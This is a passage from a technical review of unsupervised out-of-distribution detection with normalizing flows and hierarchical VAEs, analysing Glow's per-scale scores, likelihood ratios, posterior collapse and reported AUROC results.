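| Last scale, c3 | 92.9 | 82.8 |
| Ratio to a general Glow | 93.9 | 89.2 |

On SVHN, the last scale misranks about 7 pairs in 100, compared with 13.5 for the contribution of the 8 × 8 scale alone. Dimensionality cannot explain the difference, because z2 and z3 both have 768 dimensions. The features that reach the 4 × 4 scale must therefore differ in kind from those at the 8 × 8 scale, which fits the result of exchanging z3.

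The bound L>2 reached only 69.3 on the same pair of datasets. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but the flow may do better because its last-scale score does not involve comparing a typical guess with the actual pixels, as L>2 does.

The gain on LSUN is smaller. The whole likelihood already ranked more than half of the pairs correctly, and the last scale still misranks about 17 in 100. Still, c3 is useful because it improves both results, whereas reversing the whole likelihood would fix only the one on SVHN.

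Two far-distribution tests are limited evidence that a detector works generally. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) ran 73 experiments with detectors that need no class labels, only one of which was CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Methods that did extremely well on some datasets often did poorly on others.

### The ratio to a general model

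The ratio in the table compares the CIFAR-10 model p with a second Glow, r, trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large collection of 32 × 32 pictures from the internet. The score is log p(x) − log r(x). Schirrmeister and colleagues train r on this much broader range of pictures, rather than on noisy training images as Ren and colleagues did for their background model, so that r captures what natural images have in common.

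Using the same architecture for both models also cancels the bias that convolution introduces. As one reviewer observed, the ratio worked poorly when the two models were of different kinds, presumably because their biases differ. The AUROC of 93.9 on SVHN is close to the 93.1 that Ren and colleagues obtained with PixelCNN++. Another reviewer asked whether the 93.9 was an average over several training runs. Schirrmeister and colleagues also devised an outlier loss, a training term that lowers the likelihood of images from the general dataset.

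Taking the ratio at the last scale does not work best, although it should if the ratio removes what all images share and the last scale leaves out low-level detail. One of the reviewers thought this result cast doubt on the reasoning behind both methods.

The correlations suggest a simpler explanation. If the scores of two models have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). For the whole likelihood, ρ is 0.99, so subtraction reduces the variance to 0.02σ². This removes nearly all the irrelevant variation between images and makes small differences visible. For the last scale, ρ is 0.26, and the variance grows to 1.48σ² because there is little shared variation to remove and the second model mostly adds noise. This calculation is rough, since the reported values are rank correlations and may not hold exactly for the CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images models.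 But it shows that the two methods can each work for the stated reason and still combine badly.

### Whether the last scale needs a general dataset

One reviewer doubted that a dataset as broad as Tiny Images could be found for sounds or for semiconductor inspection images. The last-scale score appears to avoid this limitation because it uses a single model and involves no subtraction.

However, the models in the main results had already learned from Tiny Images. The code for *hierarchical anomaly detection* requires users to train a Glow on Tiny Images first and then fine-tune it on each of the other datasets. The 92.9 on SVHN therefore comes from a model trained on a huge variety of images before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. This could matter a good deal, because the likelihood does not determine how features are divided between the scales. The features at the last scale depend on how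 training proceeds, and a Glow trained from scratch on 50,000 photographs may divide features differently from one that starts with general visual features. The main results alone do not support the claim that the score works without a general dataset.

The CIFAR-10 model starts fine-tuning as a copy of the general model, so the ratio is initially zero for every image. After fine-tuning, the ratio measures how much the training has raised or lowered each image's likelihood. An SVHN image gets a low score because fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 either lowered its likelihood or raised it less than it did for CIFAR-10 images.

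The two datasets also overlap, because the images in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images. According to the instructions in *hierarchical anomaly detection*, the main experiments did not exclude them, so the general model may have been trained on the same images that later served as familiar test images. This probably has little effect, because CIFAR-10 makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the 80 million images. Any effect would hurt the ratio by raising r for familiar images, but it could slightly help the last-scale score of a model that began as a copy of r.

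Tiny Images is no longer available from its creators. The Next Web (2020) reported on 1 July that MIT had removed the dataset and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Its categories came automatically from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and included derogatory terms. The creators said the dataset was too large, and its images too small, for people to check it reliably by eye. Researchers who comply with the request can use the pretrained models that Schirrmeister and colleagues published or train new ones on another general dataset.

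### Later scores that separate the scales

Later summaries mention the ratio more than the last-scale score. Doorenbos and colleagues, and Kim and Yoon, both describe the second model that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained, but not the division by scale. Related ideas have continued to appear in other kinds of model, though.

*Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) evaluates flows that build an image from coarse to fine. When trained on CIFAR-10, these flows assigned higher total likelihood to SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and constant-colour images than to CIFAR-10. For the multi-resolution structure to help detect unfamiliar images, the resolutions' contributions to the likelihood have to be scored separately, or at least weighted differently.

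*U-Flow* (2022), a detector that maps anomalies within an image, reweights the scales because summing over channels gives more influence to scales with more channels. This evens out their influence, but the score loses its precise probabilistic meaning. The same change would probably not be enough for Glow on SVHN, because the 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 scales already have equal numbers of dimensions, and one of them ranks the datasets in the wrong order.

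Wavelet flows remove the ambiguity in how the likelihood divides between scales. They split the image with fixed filters instead of learned layers. A Haar filter, for example, replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with a scaled average and keeps the differences separately as detail. Repeating this n times gives a coarse image V_n and detail coefficients D_1 to D_n, and the log-likelihood becomes

log p(x) = log p(V_n) + Σ log p(D_i|V_i)

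apart from a constant that depends on the scaling of the filters. Each term is the density of a quantity that is the same for every model, so training cannot move likelihood from one scale to another. As *Wavelet Flow For Extragalactic Foreground Simulations* (2025) explains, the terms can even be trained independently of each other. That work uses the model to simulate maps of the sky and not to detect unfamiliar ones.

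A wavelet flow uses a fixed filter, so its coarsest level is only a thumbnail of the image. Three Haar steps reduce a 32 × 32 colour image to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers, too few to tell a cat from a dog. Glow's last scale has the same 4 × 4 grid but 768 numbers, and the network learns which information to keep in them. The coarsest term of a wavelet flow is therefore a poor substitute for c3 when the aim is to find new objects. *Fast light-field 3D microscopy with out-of-distribution detection and adaptation* (2023) predicts the coarsest volume with an ordinary convolutional network instead of modelling its density. It uses flows only for the detail, conditioned on features that other networks extract from external inputs.

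Detail is also the right part of an image to model for detecting changes in image quality. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) studies covariate shift, where the appearance of images changes but their subject does not. Its flow models the high-frequency part of an image, the opposite of Schirrmeister and colleagues' choice. With the high-frequency part alone, AUROC was 65.5. When the flow could also use the low-frequency part as context, AUROC rose to 74.9 and the bits needed to encode the detail fell from 9.85 to 5.48 per dimension, which suggests that how surprising an edge is depends on what surrounds it.

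A user who does not know what kind of novelty to expect cannot choose a scale in advance. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) addresses the same problem in models that estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood at several levels of added noise. The method it builds on computes the size of the gradient at every level and learns which combinations are typical of familiar images, so the user does not have to pick a level. c1, c2 and c3 could be treated the same way. An image with an ordinary total that is divided unusually between the scales would then stand out, whichever scale was responsible.

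Isolating part of the likelihood is harder in more recent flows. A continuous normalizing flow moves an image gradually to its latent code along a path that a network defines, without outputting parts of the code along the way. When the network is a transformer, every part of the image can influence every other part. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) identifies this global coupling as the obstacle to examining one part of the flow on its own. Its Lagrangian sub-flow framework examines a part whose scale can vary, while the rest of the flow still provides context.

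## The likelihood ratio between two bounds of one hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE does not split its log-likelihood into an exact sum over levels, as Glow does over scales. It only provides lower bounds. Havtorn and colleagues found a use for this by taking two bounds for the same image and subtracting one from the other:

LLR>k(x) = L(x) − L>k(x)

Here L is the ordinary ELBO, and L>k is the looser bound that infers only the latents above level k. Their difference is called a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A high LLR marks an image as OOD. Ren and colleagues, and later Schirrmeister and colleagues, needed a second model for their ratios, but both terms of this ratio come from one model trained on one dataset.

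### How the likelihood cancels

Both bounds equal log p(x) minus the divergence of their latents from the true posterior p(z|x). Subtracting one from the other therefore removes log p(x), the term that favours simple images:

LLR>k = KL( p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The first divergence is large when the upper latents predict the lower ones poorly. The second is the encoder's error, which works against detection because a large error on an unfamiliar image lowers L and therefore the score.

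Havtorn and colleagues reduce the encoder's error with the importance-weighted bound. Instead of one set of latents, the encoder supplies S sets, and each set z_s gets a weight w_s = p(x, z_s)/q(z_s|x). The bound is the expected logarithm of the average weight:

L_S = E[ log (1/S) Σ w_s ]

With S = 1 this is the ELBO. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved that more samples never loosen the bound, and that it approaches log p(x) as S grows, provided the weights are bounded. In that limit the encoder's error disappears from the score:

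LLR>k_S → KL( p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

Only L uses the extra samples, because the method depends on L>k staying loose. If L>k used them too, it would also approach log p(x), and the score would shrink towards zero for every image.

### What the score compares

The chain rule for KL divergence splits this limit into two parts:

KL( q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z>k|x) ) + E_q[ KL( p(z≤k|z>k) ‖ p(z≤k|z>k, x) ) ]

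The first part is the encoder's error on the upper latents. The second measures how much the lower latents predicted from the upper ones differ from those the image implies. Neither part compares the upper latents with their prior, p(z>k). Both bounds contain log p(z>k), so it largely cancels in the ratio, along with the likelihood. An image could therefore have upper latents that are very improbable under the model and still get a low score, as long as those latents predict its details well.

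Havtorn, Hauberg and colleagues (2021) do not write out this step. In the slides of their conference talk, *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, they conclude that the importance-weighted score detects OOD images on the basis of the topmost latents. This is right in the sense that the upper latents supply the prediction, but the score does not measure how unusual those latents are. A new kind of object raises the score only if the model cannot describe the object well with the upper latents it has.

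### A worked example

A model with one pixel is enough to show how the score behaves. Hold the top latent fixed, so that it predicts a mean m for the lower latent z1:

z1 ~ N(m, 1) and x ~ N(z1, 0.1)

The second number in each bracket is a variance. The pixel x is then m plus two independent noises, with a total variance of 1.1, which gives

log p(x) = −½ log(2π × 1.1) − (x − m)²/2.2

If the encoder gives the exact posterior for z1, the ELBO equals this log-likelihood. L>1 instead draws z1 from N(m, 1) and averages log p(x|z1). The average of (x − z1)² over those draws is (x − m)² + 1, so

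L>1 = −½ log(2π × 0.1) − [(x − m)² + 1]/0.2

The difference, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

LLR>1 = 5 − ½ log 11 + (5 − 1/2.2)(x − m)² = 3.80 + 4.55(x − m)²

| Distance of x from m | L | L>1 | LLR>1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −4.77 | 3.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −9.77 | 8.35 |
| 2 | −2.78 | −24.77 | 21.98 |

(The columns are rounded separately.) The result should equal the KL divergence from the conditional prior to the posterior, and it does. The posterior for z1 is a Gaussian with mean m + (10/11)(x − m) and variance 1/11. The standard formula for the divergence of N(m, 1) from it gives

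½[ 11 + (100/11)(x − m)² − 1 − log 11 ] = 3.80 + 4.55(x − m)²

The formula includes the distance between the pixel and its prediction, but not the reason for it. The pixel may belong to an unfamiliar object, or to an unusual fabric on a familiar shirt. So the score rises with any detail that the upper latents fail to predict, even if the detail is unrelated to what the image shows. Havtorn and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their definition.

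The example also shows that simple images keep some of their advantage even after the subtraction removes log p(x), because they have less detail to mispredict. For pixels that the model generates, (x − m)² averages 1.1 and the score averages 8.80. A pixel that matches its prediction exactly scores only 3.80. An unfamiliar image with little detail could therefore score lower than most familiar ones if the upper latents get its broad areas of colour right.

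A poor encoder can make the score miss an unusual detail completely. Suppose the encoder ignores x and always returns a Gaussian with mean m and the correct variance of 1/11. Its error is exactly 4.55(x − m)² nats, which cancels the part of the score that depends on distance, so every pixel scores 3.80. Enough importance samples would restore the cancelled part.

The same encoder fault has the opposite effect on likelihood regret, which is the gain in the ELBO from re-optimising the encoder for one image. In this example, likelihood regret is zero with the exact encoder and 4.55(x − m)² with the faulty one. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the encoder's failure to detect unfamiliar images, whereas LLR>k works best when the encoder does not fail.

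The estimate of L>k is noisy because it uses random draws from the conditional prior. With a single draw of z1, the estimate of L>1 has a standard deviation of 7.1 nats at distance 0 and 21.2 nats at distance 2, where it is about as large as the score itself. The noise partly averages out over thousands of pixels, and more draws reduce it further. On their trained models, Havtorn and colleagues found that the estimated score had a higher variance than the ELBO but a lower variance than L>k. They attribute this to the terms that the two bounds share.

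### The models and the tests

For each training set, Havtorn and colleagues trained a plain hierarchical VAE with bottom-up inference. They used two measures to protect its upper levels from posterior collapse. Skip connections link each latent to the one two levels away, in both the encoder and the generative model. A scheme called free bits exempts the first 2 nats of each latent's KL term from the training loss for 200 epochs, so reducing the term below 2 nats doesn't lower the loss. The exemption then shrinks to zero over the next 200 epochs.

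They chose bottom-up inference because it makes the top latent depend on all the latents below it, which they suspect helps the top latent represent what an image shows. They left open whether purely top-down models, which are easier to train, would work as well for detection. For CIFAR-10 they also trained a ten-level BIVA.

The main tests are the two standard demonstrations of the inversion, FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Both compare equal numbers of test images from each dataset. No pair in the paper matches similar photographs that differ mainly in object class, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method detects new objects in otherwise familiar images.

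| Test and model | ELBO | L>2 | LLR>k | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST, plain | 26.8 | 71.2 | 96.4 (k = 1) | 98.8 |
| The same, with 250 importance samples | | | 98.4 (k = 1) | |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, plain | 8.3 | 69.3 | 81.1 (k = 2) | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, BIVA | 9.0 | 71.9 | 89.1 (k = 2) | |

The entries are AUROC values. The likelihood-regret results come from Xiao and colleagues, who used a VAE with a single 100-dimensional latent vector, so that column uses a different model as well as a different score.

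The ratio detects unfamiliar images better than either bound alone. With the plain model, it improves on L>2 by about 27 points on MNIST and 12 on SVHN. This fits the earlier estimate that log p(x) offsets about a quarter of the useful difference between the greyscale datasets but only a tenth between the colour ones.

Importance samples help on MNIST, with most of the gain coming from the first 250. AUROC is 96.4 with one sample, 98.4 with 250 and 98.6 with 1,000. Their effect on SVHN is unclear. The paper's appendix gives the same AUROC as the main table, 81.1, and states that all results in the appendix use 1,000 samples. Either the main table's figure also uses 1,000 samples or the extra samples made no difference.

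A detector with an AUROC of 81.1 would be hard to use in practice. At the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the house numbers, the plain model also flags 39 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With BIVA, the false alarm rate drops to 17 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that Xiao and colleagues report for likelihood regret.

Havtorn and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, and some of their claims go further than their own table supports. They write that the ratio outperforms WAIC, an ensemble method that uses disagreement between five Glow models, but WAIC scores 100.0 on SVHN in the table. They also write that the ratio beats every method that uses class labels, but one such method reaches 98.6 on MNIST and 99.1 on SVHN. That method measures how far an image's features in a classifier lie from those of the known classes.

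A comparison on the same model is more informative. Havtorn and colleagues applied Serrà and colleagues' input-complexity correction to their own plain hierarchical VAE and scored 83.3 on SVHN, slightly above the likelihood ratio's 81.1. They reasonably classify the correction separately, because choosing a compressor builds in assumptions about the data. Still, a general-purpose image compressor did at least as well on this dataset pair as the upper levels of the hierarchy.

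### How much depends on k

Subtracting the average bits per dimension for the ELBO from those for L>k gives the average score at each k:

| Model | Images | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 14.1 | 50.6 | 72.0 |
| | SVHN | 7.6 | 61.4 | 91.3 |
| BIVA, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 5.3 | 16.2 | 33.8 |
| | SVHN | 4.3 | 22.8 | 56.7 |
| Plain, trained on FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.056 | 0.159 | |
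| | MNIST | 0.284 | 0.564 | |

At k = 1, both CIFAR-10 models give the house numbers a lower average score than the familiar photographs. This is the same inversion as in the likelihood, even though log p(x) has cancelled in the ratio. It is expected from the one-pixel example. At k = 1 the score measures how much local detail cannot be predicted from z2, and house numbers have less of this detail than photographs of animals and vehicles. The order becomes correct only at k = 2.

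The greyscale averages are in the right order at both levels, with digits scoring about five times as high as clothing at k = 1 and three and a half times as high at k = 2. The AUROC is also better at k = 1. So no value of k was best for both training sets. On the colour images, the wrong choice would probably have made the detector worse than chance, but this cannot be confirmed from the averages alone, and Havtorn and colleagues do not report the AUROC of the ratio at k = 1 on SVHN.

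The same k also means different things in different models. In the plain CIFAR-10 model, k = 2 leaves only a top latent of 32 numbers for the encoder to infer. In the ten-level BIVA, the encoder still infers eight levels at k = 2. The lowest, z3, is a 16 × 16 grid with 32 channels, or 8,192 numbers, and the seven above it add 252. These eight levels make up over half of the model's latent dimensions. (A table of settings in the appendix gives smaller latents, but z3 would still have 1,536 numbers.) A grid of that size can keep plenty of spatial detail, so the 89.1 is not evidence that the top of the hierarchy detects unfamiliar content on its own.

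This also complicates Havtorn and colleagues' explanation for BIVA's advantage. BIVA encodes CIFAR-10 at 3.46 bits per dimension, against 3.74 for the plain model, and they suggest that larger models with even better likelihoods may detect OOD images better. That may be true, but the two models differ in what they infer at k = 2 as well as in how well they fit the photographs.

### Choosing k without unfamiliar examples

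For every OOD dataset, Havtorn and colleagues report the k that gave the highest AUROC on that dataset. Finding it requires images already labelled as OOD, which a user guarding against unknown inputs would not have. They describe the method as fully unsupervised, which is true of the training and of the score for a fixed k, but not of the reported results.

The plain greyscale model has only two useful values of k, so choosing the better one cannot inflate the results by much when both work. The choice matters more when one of them fails, as the averages suggest for SVHN. The best value also changes for reasons unrelated to content. The FashionMNIST model did best at k = 2 on Omniglot but at k = 1 on the inverted version, whose characters have the same shapes. Its score on the original Omniglot was 100.0, so k = 1 may have been almost as good there.

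Havtorn and colleagues propose a rule for practical use that needs no OOD examples. The user computes LLR>k at every k for a set of in-distribution test images and keeps the resulting distributions as references. A new image counts as OOD if its score differs significantly from the reference distribution at any k. If it differs at several, the user takes the k at which it differs most. They expect that choosing k for each image could do slightly better than choosing one k for a whole dataset, but they report no test of this.

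The rule differs from the detector behind the published results because a score can "differ significantly" by being too low, while the AUROC calculation treats only high scores as suspicious. Applied in both directions, the rule might count the unusually low scores of house numbers at k = 1 as evidence that they are unfamiliar, whereas the ordinary score would rank them as familiar.

It also raises more false alarms as the number of levels grows. If the threshold at each k is set so that 5 per cent of familiar images exceed it, two independent tests would flag 9.75 per cent of familiar images at least once, and nine tests, as for a ten-level BIVA, would flag 37 per cent. The scores at different k share the same ELBO and overlap in other ways, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent unless every test flagged the same familiar images. Dividing each test's error rate by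 nine would bring the total back to 5 per cent at most, but the tests would then miss more unfamiliar images.

A year after the ICML paper, its four authors co-wrote *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* with Bergamin, Mattei and others (2022). The paper treats OOD detection as a statistical test with a controlled false-positive rate and makes no assumptions about the OOD data. It combines the typicality test with Rao's score test, which examines the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Both tests work with any differentiable generative model.

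They combine the two tests with Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and calculates the probability of getting a product at least that small by chance. The combined result can be convincing even when the evidence from each test is weak. For example, two independent tests with p-values of 0.04 and 0.05 have a product of 0.002 and a combined p-value of 0.002 × (1 − ln 0.002), or about 0.014.

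The same idea could combine the evidence from every level, so that a user wouldn't have to choose k. Fisher's formula assumes independent tests, but the scores at different k are not independent. To account for this, a user could compute the combined statistic on held-out familiar images and set the threshold from its actual distribution. This would control the false-alarm rate without any OOD examples, but experiments would be needed to measure how many unfamiliar images it catches.

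### Where the plain ELBO does better

The ratio does worse than the ELBO when the plain model is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, scoring 93.9 against 99.2. L>k also did worse than the ELBO on this pair. Here a low log p(x) is good evidence that an image is unfamiliar, and the subtraction discards that evidence. Likelihood regret has the same weakness. On this pair, Xiao and colleagues measured 98.2 for the likelihood of their VAE and 92.4 for the regret.

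The ratio also scores below the ELBO, by a smaller margin, on SmallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys, when the grey scale is inverted. With the FashionMNIST model, the ELBO scored 96.5, L>1 scored 99.7 and the ratio 94.1. With a model trained on MNIST, the ELBO scored 100.0 and the ratio 98.5. The ratio scored lower even though Havtorn and colleagues had access to the OOD images when they chose its k.

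Giving up a few points in the easy cases may still be worthwhile for a user who cannot predict which kind of unfamiliar image will turn up. The ratio's lowest AUROC in any of the paper's tests was 81.1, compared with 8.3 for the ELBO. On inverted Omniglot, the ratio raised AUROC from 26.1 to 95.4. Havtorn and colleagues stress the ratio's consistency across tests more than any single result.

When Havtorn and colleagues compared each in-distribution dataset with itself, the ratio scored fairly close to chance, at 48.8 for FashionMNIST, 48.9 for SVHN and 46.9 for CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 figure is for k = 1, while the result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN depends on k = 2, where L>2 did poorly in the same check.

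### Cost

Scoring an image at every level of a model with L levels takes L − 1 forward passes, which is two for a three-level model and nine for the ten-level BIVA. Each pass also takes longer as the number of levels grows, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of levels. Training took about two days for the plain model and a week for BIVA, on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

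Importance sampling can take far more computation than the extra levels. Burda and colleagues note that training computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, and the same applies to scoring. A detector that uses 1,000 samples spends most of its computation on the ELBO, however many values of k it tests.

Likelihood regret may not be much slower than the ratio, although Havtorn and colleagues criticise the amount of computation it needs. Xiao and colleagues run 100 optimisation steps on the encoder and report an average of under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as their importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood takes. The ratio is clearly faster with one sample, but the difference may be small with hundreds of samples.

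Its other advantage is that it can score many images at once. Re-optimising the encoder does not allow this, because each image needs its own copy of the network's weights. Xiao and colleagues also tried optimising only the mean and variance of the latent vector, in 300 steps. These are separate for each image, so this version could in principle process a whole batch together, but it was somewhat less accurate, with an AUROC of 84.3 on SVHN instead of 87.5.

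### Novelty in the low-level detail

All the scores that Havtorn and colleagues consider, including the likelihood ratio, rely on unfamiliar images differing from familiar ones in what they show. They expect the scores to fail if the difference lies in low-level statistics instead.

The one-pixel example suggests that noise or grain should raise the score, provided the encoder can handle it, because it adds detail that the upper latents cannot predict. Blur removes such detail and should lower the score, so a blurred photograph of a familiar object could rank as more familiar than a sharp one. Havtorn and colleagues did not test noise, grain or blur. They also left out images of a single constant colour, on which likelihood regret reaches 97.4 for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

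For low-level novelty they propose a complementary bound, L<l, which exchanges the roles of the levels. The encoder infers the latents below level l, and the rest come from the prior, without any reference to the image. Repeating the derivation of L>k with this exchange gives

L<l = E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z<l|z≥l) − log q(z<l|x) ]

where z≥l comes from p(z≥l) and z<l from q(z<l|x). The lowest latents keep the full weight they have in the ELBO. The bound falls when the latents that the encoder infers are improbable given upper latents drawn at random, so it tests whether the details of an image are typical of the training data as a whole, whatever the image shows.

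Havtorn and colleagues also suggest subtracting L>k from L<l. Both are bounds on the same log p(x), so that term would cancel as before. They left both suggestions for future work. A detector built on this difference would require choosing two levels, k and l, instead of one.

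## Keeping the upper latents informative

The score LLR>k depends on how well an image's upper latents predict its lower ones. These predictions can be better for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones only if the upper latents hold some information about the image, and after posterior collapse they hold none. In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed a training loss to counteract collapse and a score that combines all the levels.

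### Why the ELBO allows collapse

Li and colleagues explain collapse through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Let I(x; z>k) be the mutual information between the images and the upper latents that the encoder infers from them. Let q(z>k) be the encoder's distribution averaged over all training images. On average over those images, the KL term for the upper latents splits into two parts:

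E_x[ KL(q(z>k|x)‖p(z>k)) ] = I(x; z>k) + KL(q(z>k)‖p(z>k))

The ELBO subtracts the KL divergence between the upper latents' posterior and their prior, so training penalises all the information that these latents hold about the image. If the lower latents can reconstruct the image well alone, nothing offsets the penalty and the upper latents' posterior drifts to the prior.

The identity cannot fully explain why z2 collapses, since it holds equally for z1, which normally does not. In a plain hierarchy, the decoder takes only z1 as input, so information in z1 improves the reconstruction directly, while information in z2 helps only by making z1 easier to predict.

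A small invented example shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose z1 is a single number that falls into two equally common clusters, centred on −3 and 3, each with variance 1. If z2 records the cluster, its KL term is 1 bit. The model can then predict z1 with a Gaussian of variance 1 instead of one Gaussian of variance 10 that covers both clusters. This saves ½ log2 10, or 1.66 bits, so recording the cluster raises the ELBO by 0.66 bits. If the clusters are instead centred on −1 and 1, the single Gaussian has variance 2 and the saving is only half a bit. Recording the cluster would then lower the ELBO, even though the cluster is a real feature of the image.

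Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, derive an exact threshold of this kind for a two-level VAE in which every map is linear. They put a weight β1 on the KL term for z1 and β2 on the one for z2; both are 1 in the ordinary ELBO. Let η² be the variance of each decoding step and s² the fixed variance of the noise that the encoder adds to z1. The encoder learns its variance for z2. For centred data, their solution implies that a direction of variation in the images reaches z2 only if its variance exceeds

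(β2η²/s²) × max(s², β2η²/β1)

With η² = 1, s² = 0.25 and ordinary weights, the threshold is 4. Halving β2 lowers it to 1. Doubling β1 lowers it to 2, because a larger β1 increases the penalty when z2 predicts z1 badly.

Dang and colleagues found the same effects of β1, β2 and η in small non-linear networks trained on MNIST. Their formulas also show that a latent can avoid collapse without being informative. When s² is large, a dimension of z2 may stay active while encoding only the noise in z1.

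If the theory carries over to large image models, collapse can be the best solution under the ELBO, not just a failure to find a better one. Havtorn and colleagues used free bits only early in training, which can change the solution that training reaches but not the one that is best under the final loss. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to phasing in the KL term gradually, and their own method changes the loss throughout training.

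### What collapse does to the ratio

In a top-down model, L and L>k both take the upper latents from the same distribution, q(z>k|x), so the encoder's error on those latents cancels in the ratio. If the encoder is also accurate for the lower latents, the score is approximately

LLR>k ≈ E_q[ KL( p(z≤k|z>k) ‖ q(z≤k|z>k, x) ) ]

This divergence compares the conditional prior over the lower latents, which depends only on the upper latents, with the encoder's distribution over them, which also depends on the image x. (Li and colleagues leave out the x in the second.) The divergence is a sum of k terms, one for each lower level, and should be small for a familiar image if the upper latents describe that image.

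The earlier one-pixel model shows what happens when they do not. There, z1 has mean m and variance 1, and the pixel is z1 plus noise of variance 0.1. Let the familiar pixels come from the two clusters above, so that m is −3 or 3, and compare LLR>1 for a typical familiar pixel and an unfamiliar one halfway between the clusters:

| Pixel | Top latent records the cluster | Top latent collapsed |
|---|---|---|
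| x = 3, familiar | 3.8 | 92.2 |
| x = 0, unfamiliar | 44.7 | 47.7 |

After collapse, the conditional prior is the same broad Gaussian for every image, with mean 0 and variance 10, and the score becomes 47.7 + 4.95x². The unfamiliar pixel's score stays about the same, but the familiar pixel now scores higher because the prior no longer predicts it well.

In this example, collapse reverses the order of the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas Li and colleagues expect it to make them more alike. The collapsed score measures distance from the average of the training data, so a bland image close to that average would look more familiar than most of the training set, much as it does under the plain likelihood.

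Their reconstructions show collapse in a real model. They trained a five-level hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and decoded images from the upper latents alone. As in Havtorn and colleagues' model, the reconstructions of MNIST digits were good at low k and began to look like clothing at higher k, in this case k = 2. At k = 3 and k = 4, the model produced almost the same images, mostly resembling T-shirts, for both clothing and digit inputs.

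*Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) distinguishes collapse of the encoder's distribution from collapse of the true posterior p(z|x). If the true posterior equals the prior, an optimal encoder must collapse too, but the encoder can also collapse while the true posterior still depends on the image. In that case, a better encoder could recover the upper latents without any change to the generative model. If the true posterior has collapsed, the generative model has to be retrained.

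### A loss that makes every level reconstruct the image

Li and colleagues' informative loss rewards the model for reconstructing the image from its upper latents. The mutual information under the generative model is the entropy of the images minus the uncertainty that remains once z>k is known. The entropy is a constant, so raising the average of log p(x|z>k) raises the mutual information. Their training objective, to be maximised, does this for all L values of k at once:

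(1/L) Σ E[ log p(x|z>k) ] − Σ KL( q(z_l|z_{l+1}) ‖ p(z_l|z_{l+1}) )

The left-hand sum runs from k = 0 to L − 1, and the KL terms are those of the ordinary ELBO. Computing log p(x|z>k) would require integrating over all possible lower latents, so Li and colleagues replace it with a lower bound, the reconstruction term of L>k. The model therefore trains on the task that the detector later uses. The method works with both bottom-up and top-down encoders and adds no connections to the network.

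The factor 1/L keeps the numbers stable, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for it, but it also favours moving information into the upper latents. In a three-level model, a detail that only z1 records improves one of the three reconstruction terms, so it brings a third of its usual benefit while its KL penalty is unchanged. A detail in z2 can improve two terms, and one in z3 can improve all three. In a five-level model, the benefit of a detail held only in z1 drops to a fifth.

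This also means the model no longer trains purely to maximise the likelihood bound. Fine detail that no upper latent can hold may not be worth encoding. That could help OOD detection, since such detail makes smooth, unfamiliar images look likely.

### Weighting the levels

The informative loss does not settle the choice of k, which otherwise needs OOD examples. Li and colleagues' adaptive ratio avoids the choice by adding up the increments of the score from one level to the next, each with its own weight:

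LLR_ada = Σ w_k (LLR>k − LLR>k−1), where w_k = log p(x|z>k) / log p(x|z>k−1)

The increment at k = 0 is zero, so the sum effectively starts at k = 1. Both logarithms in a weight are normally negative. The weight is large where the reconstruction suddenly gets much worse.

Suppose an image has log-likelihoods of −2,000, −2,200 and −6,000 when the model infers the latents above levels 0, 1 and 2. The weights are 2,200/2,000 = 1.1 and 6,000/2,200 = 2.73. Ignoring changes in the KL terms, the increments are 200 and 3,800, so the adaptive score is 1.1 × 200 + 2.73 × 3,800, or about 10,580. Without weights, the increments would add up to 4,000, which is LLR>2. The adaptive ratio is thus the score at the highest k, with extra weight on sudden drops.

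The weighting is a heuristic that does not follow from the derivation of LLR>k, and Li and colleagues note that other measures of relevance could replace the log-likelihood. It also depends on parts of the image unrelated to the drop. If the image in the example also had a region of texture that lowered the log-likelihood by 4,000 nats at every level, the increments would stay at 200 and 3,800, but the weights would fall to 1.03 and 1.61 and the score to about 6,340. A simple image therefore scores higher than a busy one for the same loss of information. This helps when the unfamiliar images are simple house numbers and the familiar ones are photographs, but should hurt detection when the roles are reversed.

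### Results on SVHN and MNIST

The table gives AUROC for Li and colleagues' models, with the best results of Havtorn and colleagues for comparison:

| Model and score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels, ELBO | 49.9 | 55.3 |
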